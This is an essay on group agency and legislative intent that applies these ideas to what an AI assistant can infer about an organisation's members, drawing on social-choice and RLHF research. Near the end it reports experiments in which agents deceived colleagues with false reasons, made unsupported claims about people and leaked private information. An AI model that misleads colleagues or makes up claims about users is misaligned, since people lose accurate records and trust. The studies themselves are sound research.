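Groups whose members disagree about the reasons for their decisions can run into the same problem over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defense spending in June, each by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. To keep both promises without borrowing, it may have to support cuts that most of its members oppose. If it breaks one of them, it abandons a policy that a majority supported.

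A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all propositions alike, so that the group's judgment on each depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for all of them.
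- The group's judgments are always complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

Groups therefore have to give something up, and what they give up affects what an observer can learn. If one person decides every question, the record shows that person's judgments. If the group votes on the premises and derives its conclusions from those votes, the record may contain conclusions that no member accepts.

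A group can also avoid the dilemma if its members' disagreements happen to follow a certain pattern. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the middle member, so the group's judgments are exactly that person's, although the observer still has to find out who that person is.

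### What the group's conclusion reveals

In *Group agency and supervenience* (2008), List and Pettit maintain that the judgments of a group's members determine the group's judgments. But the group's judgment on one proposition generally depends on the members' judgments on many propositions, not just on that one. They call this dependence "set-wise", in contrast to "proposition-wise" dependence.

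At a second company, all three workers think the danger is minor, and the company keeps the raise. The first company gives it up, even though all three workers at each company oppose doing so. Someone could have predicted both decisions from the procedure and the workers' answers on the premises, but neither from their views on the raise alone.

So an observer can't infer from the purchase that even one worker wanted the guard. But if she knows that the company decided by voting on the premises and that the workers voted honestly, she can infer that a majority accepted each premise.

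An observer can estimate how likely a given member is to have agreed with the conclusion. Suppose that each of three members has an even chance of accepting each premise, independently of everything else, and accepts the conclusion only if he or she accepts all the premises.

| What the observer knows | Chance that a given member accepts the conclusion, two premises | Three premises |
|---|---|---|
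| Nothing about the decision | 25% | 12.5% |
| The group adopted the conclusion by voting on it directly | 70% | 68% |
| The group adopted the conclusion by voting on the premises | 56% | 42% |

A group's decision is always evidence about its members. But when the group decides by voting on three premises, a given member more likely than not disagrees with the decision. There is a 66% chance that a majority disagrees and a 9% chance that everybody does. Such disagreement is probably rarer in real groups, whose members often share information and opinions.

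The observer also learns more about the workers' priorities from the third vote, on whether the loss of pay is bearable, than from the other two. People with very different values could agree on whether a guard works, since that is a question of fact, but their answers about pay depend more on what they need and care about.

### Is the company's goal only shorthand?

Pettit concludes that some groups have minds of their own. A company that keeps its judgments consistent and acts on them behaves like something with beliefs and goals. It can also reach a conclusion that no member holds, so we can't explain that conclusion by pointing to members who share it.

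Others think that talk of a group's goals is only metaphorical shorthand for the attitudes of its members, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) attributes to Anthony Quinton. On the simplest version of this view, "the company wants a guard" means that most of its members want one. The electrocution case is a problem for that version because no member wants one.

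Kirk Ludwig's version avoids the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, he takes a sentence such as "we painted the house" to mean that there was one event, the painting, and that each of us was an agent of it, with no need for a further agent called "we". In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), Ludwig extends this approach to companies, whose members act through roles that people collectively accept. A purchasing manager who orders the guard exercises her own agency, but in a role whose function other people recognize. On this account, we can explain the company's order without supposing that the company has a mind or that the manager wanted the guard.

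A related reply is that the workers' own intentions explain the purchase of the guard if they follow the premises because each wants the company to be consistent. They opposed the purchase but supported the rule that led to it. *Shared Agency* notes that this reply makes strong assumptions about how to explain a group's consistency, which defenders of group minds can dispute.

Members may also care more about the result than about the rule. The first worker believes the danger is serious, but if she votes that it isn't, that premise fails by two votes to one and the workers keep their raise. The record would then contain a false statement of her belief, and the company's conclusion would match all three members' wishes because she had voted dishonestly.

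Evidence from real groups gives the individualists some support. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* is a first empirical test of whether the dilemma commits social science to group minds, and it finds no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) studied an international regulatory board and found that it violated List and Pettit's conditions in ways that individuals' behavior could explain. The electrocution case shows that a gap between a group and all its members is possible, but not that it is common.

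The company's purchase doesn't show that any worker wanted the guard, whether or not the company has a mind. Pettit and Ludwig could disagree about that and still agree on what each worker thought and how the company reached its decision.

### What joining in implies

The workers at least took part in a common decision, and taking part may itself be evidence of a person's values. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for people to act together, including how much each participant has to want.

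John Searle imagines people in a park who all run to a shelter when it starts to rain, and dancers who make the same movements as part of a performance. He argues that each dancer, unlike the people in the park, runs because of a further intention, which she would express as "we are performing this piece". Searle calls this a we-intention. It exists in an individual's mind, but he thinks it is a basic kind of intention that can't be reduced to intentions about what "I" will do.

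On Searle's account, a dancer who takes part has a "we-intention", meaning that she intends to contribute to something the group is doing. This doesn't show why she takes part, since she may love dancing or need the fee. It also doesn't show that anyone shares her intention. Someone who helps to push a stalled car can have a we-intention even if the person beside him is only stretching his calves before a run.

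Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of ordinary individual intentions. For Ana and Emil to share an intention to paint their house, each must intend that they paint it. Each must also intend that they do so because of both their intentions, and through plans that fit together. All this must be common knowledge between them. If Ana plans to paint the whole house green and Emil plans to paint it all purple, and neither is willing to adjust, they don't share the intention.

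Participation in Bratman's sense is fairly informative, because it implies that Ana is committed to the painting as a whole and willing to adapt her plans to Emil's, but we still can't infer her reasons from it. *Shared Agency* gives the example of legislators from rival parties who pass a law together, each for reasons that the other finds unacceptable. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) applies the theory only to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, such as two people singing a duet, and excludes an orchestra with a conductor. We therefore can't use it to infer what an employee intends when she follows her manager's instructions.

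Margaret Gilbert requires less of the participants' private attitudes. In her theory, people form a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to do something with the others "as a body". Each then owes it to the others to do their part. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast for her, Sue is entitled to rebuke him.

A joint commitment doesn't require anyone to hold the group's attitude personally. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert argues that people can share an intention without having corresponding intentions of their own. Suppose Ana and Ben agree to climb a hill, and halfway up each decides to turn back soon but says nothing. On Gilbert's view, they still intend, together, to reach the top, so the pair has a goal that neither member has. They adopted that goal without any voting procedure.

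An observer who accepts Gilbert's theory can conclude that Ana expressed readiness to climb the hill, but not that she still wants to. She may never have wanted to, since Gilbert holds that such obligations exist even when one person coerced another into joining. Critics find parts of the theory too demanding, especially the requirement that nobody may withdraw without the others' agreement. Bratman accepts that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but denies that acting together requires them.

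### Complicity without a shared aim

Christopher Kutz sets an even lower standard in his book *Complicity* (2000), where a person participates in a collective act if she intends to do her part in it, even if she doesn't want it to succeed. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, to which each airman contributed very little. Kutz argues that each was still accountable for what they did together, because each intentionally took part. Unlike a Shapley share of blame, this accountability doesn't shrink when a member makes little difference.

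On this view, an accountant who keeps the books of a company that sells dangerous heaters might be complicit. She knows what the company sells and does her part in selling it, but she works there for the salary and would be relieved if the heaters stopped selling. We can blame her for her part without showing that she is indifferent to fires, and blaming her doesn't show that she is.

The case is less clear for people who hardly think of themselves as contributing. *Shared Agency* describes an American graduate student who researches rockets with government money provided to win the space race. The student wants a career and a mortgage and has no interest in beating the Soviet Union. Whether the student participates in Kutz's sense seems to depend on whether the student intends the research as part of the effort to win the race, and the funding records wouldn't show that intention.

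Critics object that people who each intend only to do their own part may not be acting together. If Ana's part in a walk is only to move at a certain speed, she could intend to do that and also intend to trip her companion. If her part is to cooperate in a shared walk, the definition relies on the idea it was supposed to explain. Either way, the weaker the intention that participation requires, the less an observer can infer from someone's participation about what that person wants.

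### The intent of a legislature

Courts have long faced a practical version of this problem, because they often ask what a legislature intended when it passed a law. In 1992 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that the question has no good answer, since Congress is "a 'they,' not an 'it.'" Legislators have many different aims, and there is no clear way to combine them. Majority voting can't reliably do it, because it can produce any pattern of pairwise results, including cycles, as McGarvey proved.

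Doubts about legislative intent are widespread. Manning (2015) observes in *Inside Congress's Mind* that many people associate them with textualists, the judges and scholars who interpret laws mainly by their wording. But legal realists, pragmatists and followers of Ronald Dworkin have also denied that Congress has any subjective intention about the difficult issues that usually reach the courts.

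Richard Ekins defends legislative intent but rejects the idea that we find it by adding up what individual legislators had in mind. *The Best of All Possible Congresses*, a review of his book in The New Rambler, considers this defense persuasive. Ekins treats the legislature as a group that acts intentionally. In his account, its members jointly intend to make law by certain procedures, and when the legislature passes a bill, it intends the plan the bill sets out. A legislator who votes no can share the intention to follow the procedures while opposing the bill. Victoria Nourse likewise rejects what she calls "cheap intent skepticism" in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*. She argues that looking for intent means looking for the meaning of the group's decisions in their legislative context, not for imagined minds.

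Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees with Shepsle that legislative intent is a fiction but disagrees about the reason. He argues that the difficulty of combining many intentions isn't decisive, because some groups, such as corporations, act through members to whom they have delegated authority. Congress isn't structured that way. Even if he is right about corporations, it follows only that a company can intend something through the people it authorizes, and the rest of its staff might still oppose what it intends.

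An Arizona case raised the question of whose motives count. A 2016 state law, H.B. 2023, restricted who could collect other people's early ballots, and opponents said that the legislature had passed it to discriminate by race. The trial court found that a "racially-tinged" video had helped start the debate about ballot collection, but found no evidence that the legislature as a whole had racial motives. The appeals court disagreed with the result. It held that others had used most of the legislators as "cat's paws", meaning dupes who serve somebody else's aims, but didn't claim that those legislators had voted for a discriminatory purpose themselves.

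The theory comes from employment law, where it can make an employer liable for a supervisor's bias. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the law, and the majority refused to apply the theory to legislatures. The Court reasoned that a supervisor acts as the employer's agent, but legislators aren't agents of a bill's sponsor. They have a duty to use their own judgment and represent their constituents, and the Court called it insulting to suggest that they are "mere dupes or tools".

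Despite that duty, some Arizona legislators may have trusted the sponsor or followed their party without looking closely at the bill. The Court's argument is about what the law may attribute to a legislature, so a researcher studying individual legislators would need other evidence. But she would have a similar reason for caution, because a sponsor's motive, like Chloe's choice as chair, is evidence about other members only if the members are alike.

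The Court also approved of how carefully the trial court had distinguished racial motives from partisan ones. Legislators could have voted for H.B. 2023 to make voting harder for a racial minority, to give their party an advantage, or because they sincerely feared fraud, and the roll call would have recorded the same vote in each case.

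## What should an AI system that serves an organisation infer about its people?

Courts examine legislators' motives only when somebody brings a case, but an AI assistant with access to an organization's files could form opinions about everyone's motives every day. Organizations already use AI agents to process documents and search their internal knowledge, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government.

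Suppose the grants foundation installs an assistant that reads applications, minutes, help-desk tickets and payment approvals. It finds that Ben, who runs the grants program, has approved eleven payments to clinics and turned down four requests from musicians. The foundation aims to improve health in the district, and Ben's job is to refuse requests that don't serve that goal. Ben loves music. From his decisions, the assistant can learn about the foundation's goals and the duties of his role, but almost nothing about his own values.

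An AI assistant needs to infer different things for different tasks. To explain to a musician why a foundation turned her down, it needs to know the foundation's goals. To decide who should check an invoice, it needs to know each person's duties. It needs to know an employee's own values only for a few tasks, such as suggesting which of two conferences he would enjoy.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that someone who puts career before relationships looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. They also describe how a person's wish changes as it passes through institutions. A social media user wants meaningful connection, which the recommendation system records as engagement, the company as daily active users and the market as revenue. The researchers want AI systems to record people's reasons as well as their choices, but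 acknowledge that such methods are still mostly theoretical.

### What pooled ratings represent

The assistant's developers have already faced a version of this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model, which scores each answer, to their choices. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The developers usually pool the comparisons without recording who made each one.

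Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the scores represent when raters want different things. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. The best-fitting scores r satisfy

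Borda count of y = average over alternatives z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so answers with higher Borda counts get higher scores. This voting rule follows from fitting the usual formula for one person's choices to data from many people, and the developers never chose it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of raters lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant, and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 units, but raters prefer those answers in only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

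Pooling can also favor compromises that few people want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of raters who compare summaries of different lengths. The last row follows from their utilities if raters are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for raters who want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
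| Utility for raters who want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for raters who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries rank first in the pooled scores, although they have the lowest average utility. Anyone who treated this ranking as the raters' shared preference would be wrong about two of the three groups.

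The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developers show. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from 1,519 questions in American opinion surveys. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each alternative appeared could change the Borda ranking. They recommend treating a trained model as a tool for making decisions rather than as a representation of what people value.

A reward model must score answers that no rater has seen, so it relies on general features of the text. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report a proof that relying on such features can reverse a unanimous preference. The model fits all comparisons with the same few parameters, so it may fit the others better by misranking a pair on which every rater agrees.

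### Linking answers without names

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't, in general, reveal which answer has the highest average utility. Halpern and colleagues explain why developers learn little from one comparison per rater. If half the raters choose the longer of two summaries, all the raters may be indifferent, or they may be evenly split between strong opposing preferences.

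Two comparisons from each rater can distinguish these cases. When indifferent people see the same pair twice, about 25% of them choose the long summary both times. In the divided population, close to 50% do. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences. The developers need to know that the same person gave both answers, but not who that person was.

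The loss from not knowing how strongly people feel can be large. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes pooled training as building a utility function for a "mythical" representative user. It measures the loss as the best achievable average utility divided by the average that the trained model delivers. According to Halpern and colleagues, if utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each rater makes one comparison, then under any training method the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to β, a measure of how consistently people pick the option they prefer. When people pick it more consistently, their choices reveal less about how much they prefer it.

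Recent methods let developers choose the voting rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design training objectives that correspond to different classical rules. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a separate reward model to each rater and combines the models by a stated rule. Each rater's model is a weighted mix of a few shared components, so adding a person requires little data. The method protects minorities from a voting rule that nobody chose, but it also gives the developer a profile of every rater.

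### People who know the system is learning

Members may behave differently once they know that an assistant is learning from them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people, called its principals. The robot has to learn what they want by watching what each of them does, and it then tries to maximize the sum of their rewards. A principal who shares the robot with others may gain by misleading it, whereas a sole principal would have no reason to.

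Suppose the assistant asks each committee member what share of the budget should go to clinics, then recommends the average. Each member wants the average to be as close as possible to her own ideal.

| | Ideal share | What she or he asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 20% |
| Ben | 20% | 0% |
| Chloe | 60% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

Ben asks for less than he wants in order to pull the average down, Chloe asks for more, and Ana adjusts her request to keep the result at 40%. None of them could get a better result by changing only their own request. The recommendation is the same as if everyone had been honest, but an assistant that treated the requests as true preferences would be wrong about all three.

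Recommending the middle request would remove the temptation, since Ben can't move the middle by asking for less. This works because the members are choosing a single number and each wants it close to their own ideal. But Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that when people can have preferences of any kind, a rule that doesn't use chance can make honesty always the best strategy only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. Fickinger and colleagues show that this result also applies to a robot that learns from behavior, if people care much more about what the robot will do later than about their own actions.

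People have less reason to mislead the assistant when the direct results of their actions matter to them. Ben would lose a month if he spent it helping a clinic just to influence the assistant. In a follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove that honesty is always best if people care enough about the direct results of their own behavior. In a vote among three people on three options, a voter could gain by lying under a third of possible preferences if the vote only influenced the system. The share fell to a ninth when the voter's own choice also had direct consequences that counted as much as the system's action.

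These results suggest that records of ordinary work are better evidence than answers to a survey used to set the budget. The results are mathematical, though, and employees may also change their ordinary work if they learn that the assistant's conclusions affect their careers. Federal Reserve officials voiced less disagreement once their deliberations became more public.

### One assistant or one for each person

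The foundation could install one assistant for the whole committee or give each member a personal one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios. The agents shared a computing budget, a full clinic calendar, a software release deadline, or a group order or booking. In all four settings, separate agents that could message each other did worse on average than one agent serving everybody. The table gives some results for Claude Opus 5.

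| Measure of success | One shared agent | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| Software release: share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |

In each group order or booking, one person made a special request, such as having only a side dish. The shared agent honored it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The separate agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the request was in the text it was working from only 47% to 67% of the time. An observer who saw only the final order might conclude that the friends had overruled the request, when an agent had ordered too soon.

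The messages were also unreliable evidence. In more than half of the episodes with Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, an agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. A Claude model judged which claims were unsupported, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. An assistant that later read the messages to learn about the users would be learning partly from unsupported claims.

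Separate agents can do better with the right safeguards. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honored the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the same episodes without the check. In the clinic, more explicit instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams to 95%, higher than the shared agent's rate. But the fixes that worked differed between settings.

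A shared assistant reads many people's private information and must keep track of who wants what. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models in simulated workplaces whose users had different levels of authority and access. Leading models often failed to prioritise consistently when users' instructions conflicted, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on. The usual message format has only one "user" role, so developers have to put several people's words into it and mark who said what. Yang and colleagues warn that models become more likely to attribute a wish to the wrong person as conversations get longer and include more users.

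### Asking or observing

The assistant could ask people what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared asking with observing in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's choices and another received the instructions. Both predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs.

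The copy that had seen the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71%. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. About half of the participants conveyed their preferences better through choices, a quarter through instructions, and a quarter equally well through either. When they had to pick one of the two copies to act for them, they picked the more accurate one only about half the time.

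Part of the difficulty was finding the right words. Ellis and Huang also had an AI system write instructions after it faced the same choices as a participant, and those instructions predicted about as well as the choice data. An assistant might therefore get better answers by drafting a description of someone's preferences and asking for corrections.

These participants chose alone, with both options in front of them. A committee member's record also depends on traded votes, threats and which options the chair put forward, so two group decisions may reveal far less than two lottery choices did. Ellis and Huang did not test groups, but researchers could adapt their design by having committee members make some private choices and write instructions before spending several months deciding together. The researchers could then compare how well the private choices, the instructions and the committee's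 decisions each predicted what members later chose alone.

### Misjudged and exposed employees

An assistant that reads group decisions as members' opinions would repeat the group attribution error across a whole workforce. Even an accurate method can wrongly flag many people if the trait it looks for is rare. Suppose that 10 of a company's 200 employees don't care about safety, and the assistant classifies 90% of each group correctly. It will flag 9 of those 10, but also 19 of the 190 who do care, so about two thirds of the people it flags will be people who care about safety.

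Correct inferences can also cause harm. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company where personal agents divided up a team's tasks. The agents for Alice and Carol could read private messages in which the two women said they wanted to avoid their colleague Bob because he had harassed them. One of the women had to work with him, and another agent had instructions to keep asking for concrete reasons.

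In the main experiment with seven open-weight models, 135 of the 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol tried to avoid Bob. Of these, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told them to deceive. Taraz and colleagues also varied what the instructions said about confidentiality.

| Instruction about confidentiality | Agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Agents that gave no false or misleading reason |
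|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 20% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 21% |

Agents given strict instructions kept the secret, but they misled their colleagues more often than agents without such instructions. Adding an instruction never to lie didn't reduce the number of false claims. These results come from one scenario, which the researchers built to make honesty, confidentiality and success incompatible, so they don't show how often agents would mislead colleagues in a real office.

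The agents also left misleading records. Some described Alice as well suited to the other task, although she had told a friend she was unprepared for it. A preference learner that later read the team's channel might conclude she was keen on that kind of work. Her manager might then give her more of it without either of them knowing why.

### The cost of not looking

An assistant that considered only the organization's adopted goals would avoid most of these harms. But those goals often reflect what the majority wants, and the assistant would then serve outvoted members as badly as the admissions chatbot served low-income students.

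Prediction is not always a good way to fill in preferences that people haven't expressed. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) examines online consultations, where participants vote on one another's proposals but can't read them all. Some platforms use software to predict the missing votes. In one of the paper's examples, the software predicts 75% of votes correctly, yet a proposal with 80% support appears to have only 40%. In another, two groups want opposite things, but the software predicts 50% support in both. This hides their disagreement, but a standard fairness test detects no problem because the predictions are equally inaccurate for each group. On data from almost 90,000 participants, methods with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved such patterns.

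In many of these cases, someone had a wish they could have stated, and in the group orders someone did state it. Asking people and making sure their answers are received would prevent much of the harm to minorities and would not require secret profiles. Inference is still useful for deciding whom to ask and about what, particularly when people stay silent because they wrongly believe everyone else agrees.

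### A procedure for the grants committee

This is an untested proposal for how the foundation's assistant could handle a question about one member. A new secretary wants to give committee members applications they will enjoy reviewing, and asks the assistant whether Ana prefers health or music. The question is about Ana's own values, so the assistant can't answer it from the foundation's goals or her duties. The minutes list who attended and which projects won, but not how anyone voted.

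The assistant first records the committee's voting rule and its members. The bylaws require a majority. In the spring the committee, then Ana, Ben and Chloe, chose a clinic over an orchestra. In the autumn Dev took Ana's seat, and the committee chose a music school over a first-aid course.

Ana voted for the orchestra, and Ben and Chloe voted together both times because they had traded votes. An assistant that assumed everyone voted sincerely by a stable preference for health or music would infer that Ben and Chloe disagreed, because the first-aid course would have won if both favored health, and the orchestra would have won if both favored music. It would then conclude with certainty that Ana cast the deciding vote for the clinic and prefers health.

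The assistant should therefore list other explanations that fit. The percentages below assume that, before seeing the results, it considers each member equally likely to favor health or music, independently of the others.

| Explanation for the two results | Probability that Ana prefers health |
|---|---|
| Everyone voted sincerely and the majority decided | 100% |
| Chloe decided alone both times | 50% |
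| Ben and Chloe traded votes | 50% |
| Ana backed the clinic against her own taste | 0% |

The system then reports the range, which here is 0% to 100%. It shouldn't average the rows, because the files contain no evidence that one explanation is more likely than another. The secretary learns that she can't answer her question from the minutes. The range may be narrower for other questions, for instance if the committee actually decides unanimously.

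Then the assistant asks Ana. It tells her what the answer is for and who will see it, and she may decline. It could show her a few real applications and let her choose, since many people express their preferences better by choosing. She has little reason to mislead it, because she will have to review whatever she picks. If the same answer also influenced the budget, she might exaggerate, so the assistant should use it only for assigning reviews. Ana should be able to see and correct what it stores about her.

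Sometimes the assistant shouldn't name anyone. For instance, if a proposal for a clinic wins a majority in a group of three and then fails under a unanimity rule, the results may show that one member opposes it but not who. The assistant shouldn't guess, and it should be careful even about reporting the number, because each supporter knows her own vote and would learn that the opponent was one of her two colleagues.

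This procedure would leave many questions unanswered, and it can't help members who never reply. It would work better if the assistant regularly put the same questions to everyone, so that being asked didn't suggest a member's record looked suspicious. The foundation could test the procedure by having members write down their preferences privately and checking how often the assistant's ranges contained them. The foundation would also have to check how wide the ranges were, because an assistant that always reported 0% to 100% would never be wrong.
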